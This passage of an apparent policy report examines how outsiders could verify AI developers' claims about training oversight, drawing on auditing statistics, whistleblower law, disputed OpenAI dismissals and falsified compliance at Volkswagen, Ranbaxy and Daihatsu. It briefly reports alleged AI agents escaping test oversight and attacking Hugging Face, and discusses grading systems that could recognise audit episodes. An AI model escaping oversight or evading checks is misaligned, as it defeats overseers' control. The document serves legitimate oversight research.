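Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and would always leave something unreviewed.

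A small team could check many claims about coverage by reading transcripts, but would need reliable software to check most negative claims. Six people working full time for four months, as Apollo plans, have about 4,000 hours between them. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1.5% of episodes, they would need to read 199 episodes, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per transcript. To have the same chance of catching a fault that affects one episode in 10,000, they would need about 2,500 hours, more than half the project. They would also need time to establish that the list of episodes was complete, which may be harder than reading the episodes.

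Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies should not be able to observe or influence an auditor's tests. This is hard to ensure when the auditor works on the company's premises and computers. A company that supplies the auditor's laptop, for example, could in principle see which episodes the auditor opens. The harm would be smaller if the company committed to the logs before the auditor chose a sample, as described earlier.

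### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic argues that publishing everything relevant to safety could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, and gives compute and training information as examples. An outsider needs these details to check an oversight claim. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this conflict is a key sticking point more generally, because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

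Evaluators often work with several competing companies, so a developer may reasonably worry that what they learn will reach a competitor. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Privacy law also limits who may see certain datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

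Other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. In a merger, each side may send a "clean team", whose members can read the other's confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. METR has a similar arrangement for its team embedded at Anthropic, whose work is hidden even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Auditors could also run their tests in secure hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

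These measures make it harder to justify withholding information from the auditor, as opposed to the public. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. If the company claims it never graded the chain of thought, refusing to show any graders' inputs should count heavily against it, while refusing to disclose the network's architecture should count very little.

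### Who can demand access

Most current access is voluntary, but governments have some power to demand it. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access to the model and its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from January 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. Litigation can also force a company to produce records, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the state describes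 as a loss of control. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its new programme as partly fulfilling that pledge. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor couldn't use it to make a developer hand over its training logs.

### What an internal audit team could add

An internal audit team could do some of the checking. Its members are employees who examine other departments' work and report to the board instead of to those departments' managers. They could read customer conversations, architectural details and confidential totals without the risk of passing them to a competitor. They could also be present for every training run, including those no outside assessor has agreed to examine.

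Redwood Research suspected that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for checking the inputs to all the graders. Internal auditors could take on that job. Reading 20 grader inputs from each of 147 environments, at five minutes per input, would take one person about six weeks. The auditors could do this before the main run starts, whenever engineers change a grader, and again near the end of training.

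They could also prepare the evidence for an external audit by keeping a complete list of episodes, recording why engineers discarded some of them, and making sure nobody deletes the graders' inputs. The external auditor could repeat a random selection of their checks and plant faults to see whether they notice. A team like METR's could then cover much more than if it started from nothing.

Internal auditors would be most useful against mistakes and corner-cutting, because they know the company's systems and can repeat checks without notice. They offer much less protection against fraud by senior executives, who may control their budget and careers. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors want to hear about problems. An external auditor should therefore read the internal team's reports, including those that managers disputed, and find out what happened afterwards. If the team has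 examined a hundred training environments and never reported a fault, the external auditor should first test whether the team can find faults and will report them.

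## Reports from employees and other insiders

Some departures from an oversight method leave almost no trace in a company's records, so auditors may depend on somebody to tell them where to look. An engineer might turn debate off after a hardware failure, and the run's log might mention only the restart. Annotators might approve a month of labels without reading the critiques because a supervisor told them on a call to hurry. A second team might train a model with graders that see its reasoning, on chips outside the main job scheduler, and pass its outputs to the team training the released model. In each case somebody would know what happened, but an auditor sampling the records the company supplies could easily miss it.

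### Who would know

Training engineers see a run's settings and usually know why somebody changed them. People who build training environments know what inputs their own graders receive, but may never see how the graders' scores become rewards. Annotators know what appeared on their screens but not whether the developer used their labels. Staff at a cloud provider know who rented the chips and for how long, but normally not what the chips computed.

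This division of work means a claim can be false without any one person knowing it. Suppose one team generates demonstrations for what it believes is an experiment. Another team receives them as a dataset, with no record of where they came from, and uses them for fine-tuning. A third writes in the technical report that no grader saw the model's reasoning or that of any model it learned from. Each team has acted honestly given what it knew, and only somebody who talked to all three would discover the problem. A company that wanted to hide a second pipeline could divide the work this way.

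### What a report or silence is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer violated the method it claims to have used. If it did, there is a 30% chance that an insider reports it. If it didn't, there is still a 1% chance that somebody reports a violation, by mistake or out of malice.

Out of 1,000 such developers, 200 violated the method, and insiders report 60 of them. The other 800 complied, and insiders wrongly report 8. Of the 68 reports, 60 are therefore correct, so a report raises the estimated probability of a violation from 20% to about 88%. Insiders report nothing about the remaining 932 developers, 140 of which violated the method, so the absence of a report lowers the probability only to about 15%.

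These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the starting estimate at 20% and varies the chances of a report.

| Situation | Chance of a report if there was a violation | Chance if there wasn't | Estimate after a report | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Staff fear dismissal | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |
| Nobody has noticed the violation | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
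| A reward attracts more reports, including false ones | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| An auditor interviews the team in confidence | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

Employees can't report a mistake that nobody has noticed, so a lack of reports is no evidence against one. Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error affected three models before the company disclosed it, and employees could not have reported it if none of them knew. Insider reports are most likely to expose corner-cutting, because several people usually know about it and few of them have much to lose if it comes out. An honest employee has a stronger reason to report fraud, but the people who commit it will tell as few colleagues as they can.

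The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each would report with a 7% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five people reports is roughly 30%, as in the original example. With twenty people, the chance is 77%, and silence would lower the estimate to about 6%, compared with 19% if only one person knew. But colleagues rarely decide independently, since they have the same manager and hear the same stories about what happened to others who complained.

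If a violation seemed only 2% likely before the same report, the report would raise that estimate to 38%, so an outsider should want to know more before accusing anyone. A report that gives a date and a job number is much more useful than a general complaint, because an auditor can check it. A lack of public reports doesn't mean that nobody has complained, because an employee may have told a manager or a regulator in confidence.

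### Disclosures about safety practices since 2024

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work and would delay releases if necessary. OpenAI had disbanded the team and said that others would take over its work. Leike's complaint about safety culture is hard to verify, but an auditor with the job scheduler's records could have checked his complaint about computing power.

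The same month, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing terms unless the promise was mutual. It apologised for the wording but said it had never taken back vested shares, even from people who refused to sign, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company's statement confirmed that the terms existed, so people who left before then may have stayed silent because they had promised to.

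A more specific disclosure concerned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next ran its story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to move faster. The emails are good evidence that executives received a warning, but they don't show whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

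California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his allegation that the company promised the public strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI company faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations. The case compares what a developer told the public with what it allegedly knew, and a dispute about an oversight method would have to do the same.

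Other insiders have made broader criticisms. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team later that month and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Such warnings may show how worried well-informed people are, but they give little evidence of what any grader received. None of the disclosures described here included an allegation that a developer had lied about its training method.

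### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. In September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal to talk to Ryan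 Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny ever giving such information to anyone outside OpenAI.

Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he had first removed company secrets from it.

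Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers broke its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

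The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Three weeks before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. This gives OpenAI's account some support. But a company can tolerate public criticism and still resent close contact with auditors, and it can enforce a real rule selectively. It would help to know what the written policy said, how many other employees used Signal with outside evaluators, and whether OpenAI disciplined them.

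Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for some of this information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote a letter on 29 October asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It didn't, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. But Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, an outsider should give less weight to silence from OpenAI's staff, even if the company had good reasons for all three dismissals.

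### Legal protection and its gaps

A California law that predates SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred, so an honest but mistaken report can still be protected. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the older law covers reports of SB 53 violations, such as making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow the company's own safety framework.

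Suppose a developer's framework lists debate as a safeguard, and an engineer knows that her team dropped it for the last two weeks of training. She would be legally protected if she told the Attorney General. For a false claim outside SB 53's scope, like the earlier example of a blog post about mathematics, she would probably be protected only if she had reason to believe that the claim broke another law, such as one against misleading investors or customers.

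SB 53 also protects reports of danger where nobody has broken the law, but only if they come from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". The institute points out that this group might include a large share of a company's employees or just part of its safety team. The danger must also be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Two weeks without debates would rarely meet that standard on their own.

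Protection also depends on who receives the report. In the text of the section published by FindLaw, protected reports go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so an engineer who told METR about the missing debates couldn't rely on this section. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either, and according to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap for claims about human feedback, because the people who know whether the critiques appeared on screen often work for a labelling contractor.

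Covered employees get useful help in court. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also block retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. However, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation of these protections. The institute thinks this is too little to deter a large developer, though damages from a lawsuit might.

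Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform officers and directors, except any who are accused, at least once a quarter. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her suspicion. If her identity comes out and a court finds her suspicion sincere but poorly founded, this section may not protect her.

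European law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, people who work for suppliers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An annotator could therefore be protected if she reported that a developer had given regulators false documentation. A false claim in marketing material, however, might not breach the Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would give federal protection to contractors as well as employees and cover reports of some dangers that break no law.

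### Confidential interviews

Auditors can interview staff instead of waiting for someone to volunteer information. People who would never contact a regulator may answer a direct question truthfully, and a "no" from someone who ran the training is easier to interpret than a lack of reports from the whole company.

Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower programmes, among other ways to verify international agreements. They consider both relatively simple, with precedents elsewhere, but say it is unclear how effective they would be. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, while how well interviews work depends on how well those people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but the researchers warn that the technology could be abused.

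To check an oversight claim, the auditor could ask several engineers separately to draw the path from a model's answer to its reward and mark every change made during the run. If one drawing includes a grader that the others leave out, the auditor can request the job records for that grader. The difference may be innocent, since people forget details and often know only their own part of the system.

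The auditor should interview everyone on a small team, or a random selection from a large one, so that managers can't identify a source from the list of meetings. That would be difficult under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which let OpenAI choose the interviewees. Korbak wants companies to specify how staff may deal with auditors, and they should do so in advance to protect secrets as well as employees. If a company approves a secure channel at the start, an engineer who uses it can't later be accused of using an unauthorized app.

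### Rewards, mistakes and secrets

A reward can compensate whistleblowers for some of the risk they take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. SB 53's whistleblower section offers no reward. The same share of the law's maximum penalty for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not make up for losing a career in a small industry.

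Rewards also attract weaker reports. An engineer might see a run with debate switched off and not realise it was a comparison experiment whose model nobody released. Someone who expects to be fired might make an accusation to gain legal protection, and someone with shares in a competitor might hope to delay a release. A self-interested report can still be true, so the auditor should judge it mainly by whether the records support it. Paying only for confirmed violations would discourage guessing, but someone paid a share of the penalty might wait for the violation to grow before reporting it.

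Companies reasonably worry that reports will expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that whistleblower programmes accept only narrowly defined, non-public reports, and checking an oversight claim rarely requires more than that. For example, an engineer can report that job 4,417 ran without debates from 3 to 17 June and name the log that would confirm it, without copying code or describing the model's architecture. The auditor can then request that log along with several unrelated ones, so that the company can't tell which job prompted the request.

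## Falsified compliance in other industries

Regulators of cars, medicines and factories have dealt with false compliance records for decades, and investigators have documented some cases down to individual emails. In each case, one check failed and another eventually worked. Some of the checks that worked could also be used for claims about AI training, but others require measuring something that no longer exists once training ends.

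### Volkswagen's defeat devices

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States. The manufacturer submits results from a published laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. It must also describe and justify any device that changes how the emission controls work.

According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen engineers began in 2006 to design software that recognised these speed patterns. During a test, the car kept its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, within the legal limit. On the road, the software weakened the emission controls, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Under US law, such software is a defeat device. Volkswagen sent the EPA signed statements that, to the best of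 its "information and belief", its emission controls created no unreasonable risk to public health.

Some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006, but their supervisor decided to continue and effectively told them not to get caught. In 2012 some customers' cars began to break down, apparently because they were staying in test mode on the road. When engineers used a document to explain this, two supervisors told them to destroy it. Volkswagen then made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because a car being tested on rollers isn't steered.

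The official test missed all this because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test involved. Researchers exposed the problem while looking for something else. According to West Virginia University's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. The council hired the university to test three cars sold in America.

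Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the three cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third usually met the limit, except on hilly rural roads. In the official laboratory test, the first car emitted about half the limit and the second just over a third. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

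On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the second car averaged six times the emissions limit, but it stayed within the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres per hour. Inspectors who had tested it only under those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

The road tests revealed the discrepancy but not its cause, which Volkswagen hid for more than a year. In October 2014 its employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues. California's air regulator kept asking more specific questions and ran its own tests, and regulators threatened not to certify the next year's models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the California regulator that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

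That first notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The total rose to about 585,000 when regulators added cars with larger engines. In March 2015, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had assured California that those cars didn't have the same problem, and the state approved the new models the next day. The larger-engine cars emitted up to nine times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. California was already investigating one suspicious result but still relied on the company's word about a closely related claim.

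The same trick could defeat some of the tests proposed earlier for AI graders. Suppose an auditor changes the chain of thought in some episodes and sends them to the developer's grading system. If the system recognises the auditor's account, it could remove the reasoning from those requests only. The auditor should therefore mix test episodes with ordinary ones, or run the grading code on a separate computer and compare its scores with those recorded during training.

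About 40 Volkswagen employees also deleted thousands of documents. Shortly before an order to preserve documents took effect, a company lawyer had advised engineers to check what they had, and several took this as advice to delete it. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on recovering deleted records.

### Ranbaxy's drug tests

Drug manufacturers measure how long their products last by storing samples at a set temperature and humidity and testing them every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the results to decide whether to approve a drug. Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, submitted false test results to the FDA.

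The FDA (2009) set out its evidence in a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive. Ranbaxy had reported tests at intervals such as 3, 6 and 9 months, but had run some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other. In February 2006, inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, where cold might have slowed their decay. The logbooks didn't identify these samples or say how long they had been there. Two years later, inspectors found manufacturing records signed or initialed by employees who were not at the factory on the dates shown.

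Some of the errors might have been careless. When Ranbaxy reviewed 129 of the refrigerated samples, it had to correct the dates in all 171 of their test reports, and found 122 cases in which somebody had copied results incorrectly. But it is hard to accidentally run a nine-month test on the same day as a three-month test. An auditor trying to distinguish fraud from error should look for records that are hard to produce by accident, instead of just counting mistakes.

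Even Ranbaxy's corrected reports contradicted each other. In July 2007 the company sent the FDA a set disclosing that it had refrigerated some samples of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for up to 116 days. In November it sent a set for the same batches to another part of the FDA, and this one didn't mention refrigeration. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set. The FDA found the contradiction by comparing the two sets. An AI regulator could likewise compare a developer's answers to different agencies.

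People at Ranbaxy had known about serious problems for years. In 2003 and 2005, outside consultants warned the company about manufacturing violations. Dinesh Thakur, an executive, investigated internally, and in late 2004 his boss told a board committee that Ranbaxy had falsified data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries, according to Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013). An FDA reviewer reading a typical application would have seen only satisfactory results.

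Thakur later filed a whistleblower lawsuit. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and fines and settlements totaled $500 million. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

Drugs with false records weren't necessarily defective. In 2009 the FDA said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy drugs on sale failed its quality specifications, according to Rediff's *Ranbaxy forged data, test results*. But Ranbaxy later admitted that it had continued to distribute a batch of an acne drug for 13 months after the batch failed a test.

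US law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the manufacturer broke the rules for making it, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets. A law on oversight methods could work the same way. A regulator would have to prove only that a developer had skipped the required debates, not that skipping them had made the model dangerous.

### Rules for manufacturing records

The FDA's rules on data integrity require companies to keep reliable evidence of how they made and tested a drug. Under the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), employees should record work when they do it, and each record should identify who did it. Companies must keep failed results and justify any decision to exclude them. An audit trail, a computer record of who changed what and when, lets inspectors reconstruct what happened.

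The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists violations that the FDA has described in warning letters since 2014. Most have a plausible equivalent in AI training.

| What the FDA found | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Staff disabled an audit trail | Engineers turn off the logging of graders' inputs |
| Staff ran "unofficial" tests | A team trains a model outside the official records, then uses its outputs as demonstrations |
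| Staff kept testing until a product passed | Engineers repeat a comparison of graders until the chain of thought seems to have no effect |
| People signed for reviews they hadn't done | A manager certifies grader inputs that nobody read |
| Staff recorded work they hadn't done | A log lists debates that never took place |

Timestamps from an independent service would have made Ranbaxy's false dates much harder to produce, but they would not have revealed the refrigerated samples, which the logbooks left out. Inspectors found those samples by opening the refrigerators at the factory. Similarly, an auditor might use job records to find episodes missing from a developer's list.

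Mezher (2018) notes in *Data Integrity Q&A* that the FDA allows companies to concentrate on the greatest risks rather than apply equally strict controls everywhere. An AI developer could reasonably put its strictest controls on graders' inputs and changes to reward code, and keep simpler records of experiments that never influence a released model.

### Certification tests at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car manufacturer owned by Toyota, falsified certification tests for decades. In April 2023 the company disclosed, after an insider's report, that it had modified door linings for side-impact tests. In December an independent committee commissioned by the company reported 174 irregularities affecting 64 models and three engines, including cars sold under other brands. The earliest dated from 1989, and the number had grown since 2014.

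The committee classified most of the irregularities (143) as false statements in documents, 28 as improper modifications or adjustments, and three as manipulation of original data. In some crash tests, staff used a timer to set off an airbag that a sensor was supposed to trigger. In some head-impact tests, they reported a result from one side of the car as though it came from the other.

The committee mainly blamed the pressure of extremely tight development schedules. After Daihatsu developed a successful car very quickly in 2011, short schedules became normal. Certification came near the end of development, so a failed test could delay the launch, and staff felt they had to pass the first time. The committee didn't find that the company had organised the cheating, but it held senior managers responsible for creating these conditions and failing to notice the results.

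This resembles the earlier example of a team that drops debates for the last two weeks of training. Managers can cause this without ordering anyone to lie if they fix a release date, leave no time to repeat failed work, and ask for a form saying that the work is complete. An auditor could look for this risk in advance by comparing the time the promised method should take with the time in the schedule. If the debates need 20 days and the schedule allows 12, the auditor should examine that part of the run especially closely.

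### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Daihatsu's staff falsified their own tests, but an outside auditor may also report false results if the company it audits controls its pay. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested ways to prevent this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to commission annual environmental audits, and they chose and paid the auditors, who sent the results to the regulator.

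The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

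Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed about seven in eight. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

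The experiment is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, because the factories were assigned to the two systems by chance. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors randomly, paying them centrally or back-checking their work. The auditors were also small firms competing for cheap, routine work. An evaluator with a worldwide reputation might resist pressure better, though a contract as large as Anthropic's with Accenture would also give it more to lose.

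Back-checks might work even better for AI training records than for factories. A factory's emissions change from hour to hour, so a second reading may differ even if the first was honest. If a developer has preserved its graders' inputs, a second auditor can read the same episodes months later. The first auditor would know that someone might repeat any part of the work, but not which part.

### Where the comparison breaks down

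Volkswagen's critics could measure the cars' emissions again because the cars were still producing them. But an observer can't go back and watch a debate that two models held during training and, as explained earlier, can't tell from the finished model's good behaviour which oversight method produced it. The closest equivalent to the road test is to observe training as it happens, without telling the developer which episodes the observer will inspect.

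The researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because they could obtain cars and test them on the road with their own equipment. Outsiders have similar freedom to study how open-weight models behave, but the developer keeps the graders and training episodes and usually decides who sees them.

Ranbaxy and Daihatsu are closer matches because their false claims concerned past procedures. Retesting a tablet might show that it is still effective, but not that anyone tested it in its third month. A new crash test might show that a car is safe, but not that the original test was done as certified. In both cases, investigators had to compare the official account with other evidence, such as the contents of refrigerators or attendance records. The annotators' pay records and counts of requests to a judge discussed earlier could serve the same purpose for AI training.

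Those industries also had more precise rules. Ranbaxy's own protocols specified when to test each sample and how to store it, so departures were easy to recognise. A developer's claim that it used debate gives an inspector much less to compare with the records. Regulators in those industries also had more power. Volkswagen needed certificates for its next models, and it admitted cheating shortly after regulators threatened to withhold them. AI developers in the United States don't need a comparable certificate to release a model.

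### The cost of checking honest companies

A developer could fairly object that these cases were chosen because cheating was proven, so they don't show how common it is. Most companies may comply without heavy checks. The Gujarat figures cover a broader group of companies and show widespread violations, but they come from a system where false reports were routine and cheap. We can't use them to estimate what share of leading AI developers would falsify training records.

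If violations are rare, audits are an expensive way to find them. Suppose 5% of developers have violated their stated method, and an audit costing $1 million has a 50% chance of discovering a violation. Finding one violation would take an average of 40 audits, or $40 million. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which may be a larger benefit than detection, and the value to honest developers of being able to prove their claims.

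More checking doesn't always produce much more compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and chose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's usual inspections found more of the extreme violators because officials had some idea where to look. The economists estimated that inspections targeted this way reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

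This supports the earlier advice to sample the riskiest parts of training more heavily. Auditors still need some random checks, because a developer that can predict which parts will be checked can comply there and cheat elsewhere.

Extra checks can also make false records more likely if nobody allows time for them. At Daihatsu, another mandatory test on the same schedule might have produced another false form. A regulator that requires developers to review thousands of grader inputs should therefore ask how many staff will do it and how long they will have. It could also let developers report a missed review without automatically treating it as fraud, so that an engineer who runs out of time can say so instead of signing for work she hasn't done.

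Heavy penalties might deter fraud with fewer audits. Volkswagen's US criminal fine, civil penalties and earlier settlements came to about $15.3 billion, or roughly $26,000 per affected car. Even if the company had put its chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected cost would have been $2,600 per car. At the same odds, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would give an expected penalty of $100,000. In the earlier compute example, leaving out the debates would save about 49,000 chip-hours before weight updates, or $98,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A longer run could easily save more than the expected fine, so the risk of lawsuits or lost customers would deter a developer more than the statutory penalty would.
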